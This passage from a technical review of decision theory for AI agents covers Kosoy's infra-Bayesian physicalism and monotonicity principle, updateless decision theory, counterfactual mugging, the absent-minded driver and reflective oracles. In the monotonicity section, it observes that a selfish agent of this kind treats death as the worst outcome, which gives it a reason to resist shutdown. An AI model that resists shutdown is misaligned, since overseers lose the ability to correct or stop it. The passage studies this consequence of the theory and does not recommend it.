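An ordinary probability distribution can't express this difference. If the agent is certain that the program returns 1, its distribution allows only the pair (1, on). Changing the result to 0 gives (0, on), which the distribution excludes, so the transform counts the program as having run even though the lamp doesn't depend on it. Kosoy notes that with single distributions, nearly every program counts as running all the time. The hypothesis therefore has to leave the result open and specify what the world would look like under each possible result.

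The transform can also miss a program that did run. For example, a coin flip might decide whether the lamp shows the program's result or its opposite. If the physical state includes only the lamp, the lamp is on half the time for either result, and the program may count as not run. Including the coin in the state fixes this, because the two results then always lead to different states. For the same reason, the agent has to apply the transform to each of its hypotheses separately and then average, since averaging first could hide the differences that show a program ran.

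### How the agent finds itself

The agent's source code is a program that takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own code with "red room" as the input. It compares the universe in which this computation returns "raise the left hand" with the one in which it returns "raise the right hand". If the two universes differ physically, the hypothesized universe runs the agent on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. This test replaces a bridge rule. The agent needs its own source code, but it doesn't need laws of physics that refer to cameras or hands.

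Seeing a red room then affects the agent's choice without any formal update. If a hypothesis says that no part of the universe runs the agent on "red room", all the agent's possible actions there usually have the same value under that hypothesis. The hypothesis then doesn't affect which action is best, as with P3 in the three-program example.

To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the distributions in the set that give its other actions zero probability, and judges the action by the worst of them. This is another reason for a hypothesis to leave the agent's choice open. If a hypothesis gave answer 1 a fixed probability of 0.1, only that 0.1 would remain after the other answers were removed. A certain loss of 4 would then count as 0.4, and the agent would favor answers just because it was unlikely to give them. The five-and-ten problem arises in a similar way, because an agent that can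 prove it won't take an action can prove anything about what would happen if it did.

In the three-program example, each program's execution history can serve as the physical state. Applying the transform then shows that P1 and P2 run the agent, and gives no evidence that P3 does. It doesn't give two copies in P2, because both calls perform the same computation on the same observation, and under the theory there is no further fact about how many times a universe runs it. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies of it, and moving them into the same room should change nothing. But it is hard to say whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains one copy or two, or whether thicker wires would add another. Copies that see different things still count separately, because they have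 different inputs.

Kosoy also limits which runs of its code the agent treats as its own choice. Someone could start the code with fabricated memories, and if the agent had to allow for this everywhere, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. So it applies its policy only to histories in which the universe also ran every earlier stage and the recorded actions are the ones the agent would have taken. Sleep doesn't break such a history, because the sequence of observations and actions continues where it stopped. The version of UDT in the earlier sections has no such restriction.

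### Loss defined over computations

Kosoy's agents minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward. The loss depends only on which computations the universe runs and what they return. She gives several examples in her interview with Filan. A selfish agent might want the universe to run the agent's code with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics that includes a definition of "paperclip", and it wants the universe to run the computations of that model in which many paperclips exist. A sociable agent could treat a whole society as one large computation.

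A physicalist agent avoids a difficulty with Kosoy's earlier glider agent, which could recognize a Game of Life running on an ordinary computer only through a program that located the machine and printed the cells in the right encoding. The physicalist agent cares whether the universe runs the computation that updates the cells. A computer simulating the grid runs that computation, and the bridge transform can detect this from the computer's physical state.

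The drawback of this approach is that a simulated thing counts as much as the original. Filan asks about a quantum universe that simulates a classical one, and a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agrees that the loss function can hardly distinguish the two.

It can't count copies either. In the three-program example, P1 and P2 both run the agent on the same observation, so a loss that depended only on the agent's computation would treat them alike. A designer can still reproduce the example's rewards if each of the three programs also runs some long calculation of its own, whose result the agent doesn't know. The loss function can then identify the program by that calculation and set the loss to 4 minus the reward, or to 4 if none of the three calculations runs. With the remaining weight of 1/2 on other programs, the two policies have expected losses of

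$$L(\text{always } 0) = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 = 3.5$$
$$L(\text{always } 1) = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 = 3.25$$

so the agent answers 1, by the same margin of 0.25 as before.

### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp table, the triple (1, {1}, on) passed the test even when the lamp ignored the program. The transform can establish that a universe runs a program, but it can't rule this out. Kosoy's reason is that any description of the world might be coarse. A theory of quantum fields, for example, could turn out to summarize a finer level, which might run programs that don't show up in the theory.

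Because the agent plans for the worst case, this restricts what it can want. Suppose that it would lose 5 if a certain program ran and 1 if it did not. The program might always be running somewhere out of sight, so the worst case is 5 whatever the agent does, and its dislike of the program never affects a decision. Only a preference for more computation can make a difference, so Kosoy and Appel require the loss to satisfy

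$$\alpha \subseteq \alpha' \;\Rightarrow\; L(y, \alpha) \le L(y, \alpha')$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that the universe has settled more results, so by the monotonicity principle, running more computations never increases the loss. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing one must be at least as good as seeing neither, and seeing both must be at least as good as seeing only one.

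The consequences are strange. The destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. An agent can't object to a computation that amounts to a person suffering. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel propose

$$L_{\text{phys}} = \min_{h} \max_{d \supseteq h} L(d)$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that the universe runs the agent through, and $d$ over the full-length lives that could continue each one. Suppose that one copy completes its life with a loss of 3, while another dies early, at a point from which its loss could still have ended up anywhere between 1 and 9. The dead copy counts as 9, and the agent's loss is 3, that of its best-off copy. Further copies can never hurt such an agent. Death is the worst thing that can happen to it, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

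### Answers and objections

Kosoy has called the principle the most controversial part of the theory. She and Appel listed four possible responses and thought the first the most plausible:

- Humans, who can imagine worlds worse than nothing, may simply not be physicalist agents. Evolution had no need to make them so.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- An agent can never be certain that death is final. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some weight to an afterlife.
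- The strange consequences may be correct.

They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that learned its user's values and then applied the principle would choose wrongly when the only options were total destruction and something worse, but a great deal would already have gone wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, although it would usually have no reason to. As an exception, they described an AI that serves several people and builds a separate world for each, with Alice's world containing things that Bob considers atrocities. A year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew still required accepting something philosophically strange.

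The post *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces the problem further back, to the rule of planning for the worst case, and calls it a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism as a whole. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent also assumes that anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption so that hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but has not shown it. The logic of her reply is convincing, since a later version of the theory keeps the worst-case rule and drops the principle.

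One critic accepted that the theory gives consistent answers to puzzles about computation and physics, but did not see how to reach them from ordinary intuitions about when a physical process carries out a calculation. The critic was also reluctant to believe that the universe contains an assignment of results to programs on top of its physical state. Kosoy answered that she judges such a theory by whether it is coherent, meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories.

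Others doubt that an agent should care about a mathematical multiverse, in which every program exists. They see it as a tool for reasoning about the real universe, and argue that agents that care only about their surroundings would outcompete agents that have preferences about the multiverse. The opposing argument is that no agent can rule out a universe that actually runs every program, for example on an endless bank of computers, so the possibility always has some weight. A physicalist agent doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it cares only about what its universe runs. If the universe runs every program, the agent's policy usually makes little difference to its loss. The hypothesis then adds nearly the same loss to every option, so the agent decides as if it were false.

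### Comparison with proof search

In proof-based UDT, the designer supplies a description of the environment. A physicalist agent can consider many kinds of physics, since each hypothesis has its own states and the transform works on all of them. The agent still needs hypotheses that connect computations to physical states correctly. Kosoy would start from a simplicity prior that allows every possible connection and give more weight to the useful ones as the agent gains experience. She and Appel did not define this prior explicitly, but she has sketched how to build one from programs that query an oracle for the answers the hypothesis leaves open.

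Near-copies count as copies to a degree. Soares and Fallenstein's opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time. It cooperates with probability 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if the agent defects, so the universe runs the agent's computation there with a probability of at least 0.6. For an opponent that matched the agent half the time, this lower bound would be 0, as it should be, because the opponent's behaviour would not depend on the agent. Proof search handles the 80% opponent only when the opponent's code specifies the mismatch. But the 80% figure comes from the hypothesis, and the transform can't supply it for an unfamiliar program.

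The same applies to exact copies whose code is written differently. Suppose the second call in P2 goes to the rewritten function `B()`, and the agent's hypothesis leaves open whether `B()` returns the same answer as the agent. In the worst case `B()` returns 0, so answering 1 earns 0.25 and answering 0 earns 0.5. The agent therefore answers 0, like the pessimistic agent that missed a copy. A proof-based agent would find the equivalence by itself. A physicalist agent needs a hypothesis that includes the equivalence or a way to discover it, such as running experiments on a computer.

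Neither method is practical yet. Proof-based UDT needs a halting oracle to establish that no proof exists. The bridge transform doesn't need one when the lists of programs and states are finite, but the work of checking directly grows quickly. Three programs with one-bit outputs have $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of results, and there are $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ functions $s$ to test. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation needed to find a good policy depends on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a universal prior, the best policy is uncomputable. With a bounded version of that prior, it is computable but takes an extremely large amount of computation. For some very simple sets of environments, it can take little.

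### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a revision by Kosoy that replaces the original transform with a conservative one, which treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. The new transform starts from the distributions in the original that leave as many results open as possible. For the lamp that is always on, it keeps (1, {0, 1}, on) and drops (1, {1}, on), so the agent can conclude that the universe doesn't run the program.

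The loss can then take any form. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy. An agent can also object to computations that amount to suffering. This gives it a reason to think about a suffering person only roughly, since a detailed simulation would run the computation it wants to avoid. According to the post, too much such caution could interfere with learning.

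Two requirements on hypotheses remain. If the result of one program determines whether another runs, the universe must run the first program too. And if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe must run both or neither. A hypothesis still can't assign high confidence to 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in its universe calculates it.

The revision gives up the good behaviour under added information that motivated the original assumption. Suppose a program has two possible results and the universe has a single physical state. Under the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the universe doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the result is 1, it concludes that the universe does run the program. Extra information should only narrow down the possibilities, but here it introduces one that the agent had excluded. The revision also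 affects some of Kosoy's work on quantum mechanics, because several of the proofs use monotonicity. In that work, she argued that the theory reproduces the standard predictions if the universe gives every possible measurement an outcome while running as few computations as it can.

Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, which is closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that it can even be seen as rejecting physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computation. According to the post, the biggest gap is the missing learning theory. Researchers would have to define regret for these agents (how much worse they do than an agent that knew the truth from the start) and prove that it stays small. Kosoy expects that under any such result, an agent will still be able to learn that a program is running but not confidently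 learn that it isn't.

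## Choosing one policy for all the copies

An agent that has found its copies still has to decide what they should all do. If the copies make different observations, the agent can't always choose the response to each observation separately, because the best response to one may depend on how copies respond to another. Dai's first version of UDT didn't account for this, and he corrected it in 2010.

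### Dai's formalism

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of the first version, now known as UDT1. The designer lists the programs that the agent cares about and the execution histories that each might have. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to every combination $E = (E_1, E_2, \dots)$ of one history per program. The remaining ingredient is a "mathematical intuition" $M$, where $M(x, y, E)$ is the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if the agent's algorithm returns output $y$ on observation $x$. On observing $x$, the agent computes

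$$EU_x(y) = \sum_E M(x, y, E)\, U(E)$$

for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value.

In the three-program example, $M$'s task is easy because each output allows only one combination of histories. In general, $M$ has to estimate the consequences of mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved or refuted. Dai treated $M$ as a placeholder for a theory that didn't exist yet. The proof searches and random proofs described earlier are attempts to supply that theory.

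### Two copies that must answer differently

In Dai's 2010 counterexample, Omega, a hypothetical powerful predictor, copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets \$10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 runs UDT1 and considers what its algorithm returning A on input "1" would imply about its output on input "2". If it implies that the other copy also returns A, then by symmetry returning B implies that the other copy returns B, so both options look worthless. If returning A instead implies that the other copy returns B, and vice versa, both options look equally good, so the agent breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the first option in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

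UDT1.1 puts the observation aside and compares whole policies. McAllister's formula for it replaces the output $y$ with a policy $f$:

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

Here there are four policies to compare.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | \$0 |
| A | B | \$10 |
| B | A | \$10 |
| B | B | \$0 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is now harmless. Both copies run the same calculation and use the same rule to break the tie, so both select "A for 1, B for 2". Each copy then takes the action that this policy assigns to its own number.

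A UDT1 agent could also succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to include the assumption that copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. Each copy would then conclude that its assigned answer was best. But the designer would have to work out this assignment in advance and build it into $M$, whereas a UDT1.1 agent works it out itself.

UDT1.1 requires a larger search. With two possible outputs and 20 possible observations, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ policies. The agent needs to do the search only once, since it doesn't depend on what the agent observes.

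The solution relies on the labels and on shared code. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* points out that it is hard for two players to choose differently if their situations are physically identical as far as they can tell, while numbers they can see break the symmetry. (Copies that can randomize can also end up choosing differently, but randomizing raises its own problems.) If the agents have different code, they might list the labels in different orders, and a tie-breaking rule would no longer guarantee that they select the same policy.

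Even copies with no labels can go wrong if each considers only its own part of the outcome. *Re: SSA and game theory* (Finney, 2002) quotes an example that Dai had posted to a mailing list that year. Copies A and B each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are. A's choice wins their owner a good television (option 1) or a slightly worse one (option 2), and B's choice wins a stereo (option 1) or the good television (option 2). The owner values the stereo least of the three prizes, but would prefer a television and a stereo to two televisions. Suppose the good television is worth 10, the worse one 9 and the stereo 7. A copy that averages the values of the prizes it might win gets 8.5 for option 1 and 9.5 for option 2, so it chooses option 2, and the owner ends up with two televisions. A copy that compares the joint outcomes chooses option 1, and the owner gets a television and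 a stereo.

### Weights in place of updated probabilities

Neither formula contains a probability that a particular program describes the real world. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, such probabilities appear only if the agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others. The utility function then has the form

$$U(E_1, E_2, \dots) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(E_i)$$

and the fixed weights $w_i$ do the work of prior probabilities. If the agent observes something that rules out a program, it doesn't set the program's weight to zero or rescale the others. The formula is the weighted sum $V(\pi)$ in another notation.

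An agent that never updates its weights can still learn from experience. Suppose that each program $p$ shows the agent one observation, $o_p$, and that the reward depends only on the agent's answer to it. The programs can then be grouped by observation:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_o \;\sum_{p:\,o_p = o} w_p\, R_p(\pi(o))$$

Each observation $o$ has its own inner sum, which contains only the programs that produce $o$, so the agent can choose its answer to each observation separately. Dividing an inner sum by the total weight of its programs would turn the weights into ordinary updated probabilities without changing which answer is best. An updateful agent and a UDT agent therefore behave identically in this case.

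Dai illustrated the point with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score. The best policy, averaged over every possible order of draws, is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining. That is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 after a red ball or 5/9 after a white one. The agent's answer after a red ball affects only the runs that begin with a red ball, so the policy matches Bayesian prediction even though the agent never conditions on anything.

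The two kinds of agent can disagree only when a program's reward depends on the agent's answer to something that it doesn't observe there.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) constructed a case of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, which is completely honest, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the \$100 after tails. The agent first hears about the arrangement when Omega tells it that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money, so it had no chance to commit beforehand.

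Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \cdot (-100) + 0.5 \cdot 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateful agent would agree with this calculation if someone asked it before the toss. It departs from it on learning the result. Conditioning on tails removes the heads program from the sum, which leaves a loss of \$100 for paying and nothing for refusing. A UDT agent keeps both programs at their original weights, so the reward in the heads program still counts, and that reward depends on the answer to "tails". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying. Slepnev (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, sums up the attitude behind this as "You're all your copies at once."

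Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its prediction is right with probability $q$ whichever policy the agent has, paying is worth $-50 + 5{,}000q$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1 - q)$. Paying is better if $q$ is above 0.505.

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed a being called No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega, without asking them anything or offering them a choice. Let $p$ be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and $1 - p$ that of meeting Omega. In expectation, a policy of paying earns $4{,}950(1 - p)$ dollars and a policy of refusing earns $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. Other commenters replied that Nesov stipulated that Omega exists and did not mention No-mega. That is a fair reply about the puzzle, but it leaves a difficulty for UDT agents, because whether they should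 pay depends on how likely such beings were under the prior, even after Omega has appeared. The choice of prior therefore matters more for a UDT agent than for one that updates.

### The absent-minded driver

Copies can also be the same agent at different times. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem about a driver who passes two identical exits and can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can't plan to leave at the second exit only, since the two look the same. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

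$$4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

When he reaches an exit, the driver may start to reconsider. Under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he might give himself a probability of 3/5 of being at the first and 2/5 of being at the second. If he also assumes that whatever he decides now applies at both exits, the expected payoff becomes

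$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}\,[4(1 - p) + p]$$

and the best value of $p$ is now 1/3. He would abandon his plan although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect, and the new plan is worth only 1 by the original formula.

This calculation counts the second exit twice, once through the probability of being there and again through the assumption that a decision at the first exit also settles what happens at the second. Dropping either the probability or the assumption restores the original plan.

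Suppose first that the driver keeps the probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes his present action affects only the present exit. If he continues at the first exit, following his usual policy at the second is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1 = 2$. Continuing is therefore worth $\tfrac{3}{5} \cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot 1 = 1.6$, and leaving is worth $\tfrac{3}{5} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot 4 = 1.6$, so he has no reason to change his plan.

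Alternatively, he can treat his decision as applying to both exits but give each possible journey only its ordinary probability, divided among the exits he passes on it. The shares for each journey add up to its ordinary probability, so the expected payoff is again $4p - 3p^2$, and an evidential reasoner with these probabilities also picks $p = 2/3$.

### When causal reasoning supports the UDT policy

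Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) generalizes the driver's first way out. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption, under which a possible world with twice as many copies of the agent gets twice the weight. In a memoryless environment, the agent sees only its current observation, as the driver does. "Cartesian" means the description of the environment marks every place where the agent acts.

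Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times that the agent passes through state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Dividing these numbers by their total, over the states that produce the current observation, gives the agent's copy-weighted probabilities of being in each state. Let $Q_\pi(s, a)$ be the expected utility of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ everywhere else. A causal reasoner is content with $\pi$ if every action that $\pi$ might take on observation $o$ maximizes

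$$\sum_{s:\,m(s) = o} F_\pi(s)\, Q_\pi(s, a)$$

where $m(s)$ is what the agent observes in state $s$. Taylor proves that every policy with the highest expected utility passes this test.

The proof considers a small change to the policy. Suppose that on observation $o$ the agent takes action $a$ slightly more often, by a probability of $\varepsilon$, and action $b$ less often by the same amount. The change affects every state that produces $o$. For small $\varepsilon$, however, the effect of deviating in two places on the same run is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so only single deviations matter. Expected utility rises by about

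$$\varepsilon \sum_{s:\,m(s) = o} F_\pi(s)\,[Q_\pi(s, a) - Q_\pi(s, b)]$$

If a causal reasoner preferred $a$ to $b$, this amount would be positive, so the original policy couldn't have been the best. The copy-weighted probabilities are the right ones because they reflect how often each deviation would happen. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a similar result.

The theorem applies to predictors that work by running a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the predictor's simulation gives each a probability of 1/2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that taking one box is better by $0.5 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \cdot 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$ dollars, by causal reasoning alone. The probabilities change in their variant, where the predictor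 is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin and fills the box at random after heads, but simulates the agent after tails. Tails produces two copies and heads only one, so the agent gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three places it might be. Taking one box is better by about $\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1{,}000$, or \$332,667.

The same reasoning leads an updateful agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating a request for \$100, the agent that hears the request may be the simulation, run after the coin landed heads. In that case, paying would cause Omega to hand over \$10,000. The agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, so the expected value of paying is again \$4,950.

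For this to work, the agent has to doubt what it sees. *CDT=EDT=UDT* (Demski, 2019) makes this point about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that might be in a simulation can't take the sight of a full box as proof that the box is full. A UDT agent doesn't need this doubt, and it would pay Omega even if Omega had predicted its answer by proving a theorem about its code instead of running a copy.

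Cooper and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning can also work in such cases if the agent acts as if it were being simulated. They model each part of the world that depends on the agent as a function from the agent's policy to that part's behaviour. If the function is differentiable, they can always find probabilities under which a causal reasoner accepts the best policy. If the function jumps, so that a tiny change in the policy causes a large change in that part's behaviour, then in some cases no reasonable set of probabilities works.

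### Stable but inferior policies

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. A policy can pass the causal reasoner's test without being the best, just as a hilltop may not be the highest point in a region. Such a policy is stable because the agent sees no reason to deviate from it at any single place.

The three-program example has a stable policy of this kind. The expected number of copies is $1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}$ in P1 and $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}$ in P2, so an agent that sees the observation gives each of these programs a probability of 1/2. P3 contains no copies, so it gets probability 0. The table shows how a causal reasoner with these probabilities values each answer, assuming its other copies follow the policy in the first column.

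| Policy | Value of answering 0 | Value of answering 1 | Stable? | $V(\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 | Yes | 0.75 |

An agent that expects to answer 0 has no reason to change just one answer, because a single 1 earns nothing in P2. It would have to change its answers to both of P2's calls together, which a causal reasoner never considers. A UDT1 agent does consider this, because both calls receive the same observation, so this example doesn't require UDT1.1.

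Combining evidential reasoning with copy-weighted probabilities isn't enough alone to fix the problem, because the agent would make the driver's mistake of counting P2's second copy twice. Suppose the reward from P2 were 1.5 instead of 4. Always answering 0 would then be better, since P1 would contribute 0.25 to the weighted sum and P2 only 0.1875. But the double-counting agent would compare $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 0.5$ with $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1.5 = 0.75$ and answer 1.

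In a comment on Demski's post, Dai used a version of the absent-minded driver to show the weakness of causal reasoning. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the driver should obviously keep driving. But a causal reasoner whose policy is to leave is certain that he is at the first exit. He expects that if he continued he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves. Dai concluded that causal reasoning with copy weights can't coordinate even copies that see the same thing. The evidential method that divides each journey's probability among its exits can coordinate such copies, but not copies with different observations. UDT1 probably handles some cases with different observations, and others need UDT1.1. Demski, who had presented the three approaches as equivalent, accepted the correction.

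A stable policy can even be the worst one available. Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, in which Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only she cooperates and 2 if both defect. If Dorothea cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

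$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3$$

If Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite otherwise, Dorothea's expected payoff is $3F(p)^2 + 2(1 - p)$. Three policies are stable: always defecting, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability 0.88, worth about 2.19; and cooperating with probability 0.36, worth about 1.68. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best possible policy, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. An agent that tests a policy only for stability can't distinguish between them, so it also needs to compare their total values.

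### Objections to updatelessness

Many philosophers reject the idea that a choice is rational because it belongs to the most profitable policy. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for measuring rationality this way. He makes the familiar argument that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. The argument also applies to counterfactual mugging, since someone who pays Omega after tails gives up \$100 and receives nothing.

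UDT's defenders reply that an agent should be able to carry out the plan it would have chosen. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021) states this idea as a principle of dynamic consistency, that a plan is rational to choose if and only if each of its steps is rational to carry out. But Schwarz doubts that the hypothetical choice of a plan deserves so much weight. He argues that in unusual cases, having the power to choose a whole plan makes it likely that one has been "dealt worse cards". A person with that power then faces a different problem from a person who chooses step by step, so it is no defect if they choose differently.

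Another defence appeals to stability over time. An updateful agent that knew it might meet Omega would want to rewrite its own code so that it would pay. It might also avoid finding out how the coin landed. A UDT agent has no reason to do either, which a commenter on Taylor's post counts in UDT's favour. This is a practical advantage for a machine that can edit itself, but it doesn't show that an agent should pay if it has already seen tails and never made such an edit.

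The updateful agent is harder to defend in a symmetric version of the mugging. Omega asks for \$100 however the coin lands, then pays \$10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always refuses gains nothing, while one that always pays gains \$9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so it is harder to call the richer agent irrational. However, an updateful agent might also pay if it regards its answer to heads as evidence of how it would have answered tails. The example is therefore a reason not to ignore one's other possible selves, but it doesn't settle the original case, where the agent that pays loses money.

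Much of this dispute concerns agents that care only about what actually happens to them. But when an agent's reward is a weighted average over programs, the designer has stipulated that the heads program counts toward the reward, and seeing tails in one program doesn't reduce the heads program's weight. Such an agent maximizes its reward by paying, so Schwarz's objection applies to the designer's choice of goal, not to how the agent pursues it.

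Dai himself has become less confident, and writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he isn't sure UDT is on the right track. In one of his examples, most agents in a population follow UDT or a similar theory, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs and 10% causal agents, the UDT agents do better by cooperating than by all defecting, and earn an average of $0.9 \cdot 2 = 1.8$. The causal agents defect and earn $0.9 \cdot 3 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 2.8$. If they all converted to UDT, they would earn only 2, so they have no reason to convert.

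Kosoy replied that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock does better than a sensible driver facing an equally sensible opponent. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory, whereas causal decision theory is a serious rival. Dai's example shows that UDT agents don't always earn more than their neighbours, which weakens any argument for UDT based purely on who ends up richer.

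Dai also points out that UDT can't represent a common kind of selfishness. A person who had been copied might want money to go to herself rather than to the copy, but UDT's utility function takes only the execution histories of programs, and nothing in a history marks one of two identical copies as "me". Kosoy regards such a preference as a failure of rationality, comparable to wanting one thing now and planning to want another later, because the copies would have done better to agree in advance to care about each other. That may be good advice, but people still have selfish preferences of this kind. A designer who defines a reward over programs avoids the problem because the reward doesn't refer to any particular copy.

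## Defining an agent that can predict itself

To compare policies, an agent has to predict what a program that contains it will do. AIXI can't do this, because choosing its actions takes more computing power than any environment in its prior has. Researchers have since designed versions of AIXI that can predict themselves using a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Nearly all of these agents are updateful. An attempt to build an updateless one had difficulty with random choices, which the agent's copies have to make together.

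### Why AIXI is missing from its own prior

AIXI's prior contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. Meulemans and colleagues explain that AIXI's weighted average over these environments can be approximated in the same way, but AIXI's choice of action can't. A world containing a second AIXI agent is therefore not among the first agent's hypotheses, and the first agent may never learn to predict it.

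Adding the missing policy by hand doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agents A and B each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. If B adds A's policy to its list, B's predictions change, and so may B's best policy. A's list may lack this new policy, and adding it may change A's best policy. The designer needs a class of policies that already contains the best policy for an agent that doesn't know which member of the class it faces. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993 and required each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns positive probability to what the other players actually do.

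Even a small grain of truth is enough for learning. If the agent gives the true world a prior weight of $w$, its expected prediction errors over its whole life total at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, that is 10 bits. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually become negligible.

For two decades, researchers knew only small classes with this property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. But if someone adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class.

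### Reflective oracles

No ordinary program can correctly predict every program that is able to consult it, because a program could ask for the prediction and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this trap by sometimes answering at random. It answers questions of the form "does program $T$, given input $x$, print 1 with a probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. If $T$ always prints either 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes with probability

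$$O(T, x, p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(T(x) = 1) > p \\ 0 & \text{if } P(T(x) = 1) < p \end{cases}$$

If the two numbers are exactly equal, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

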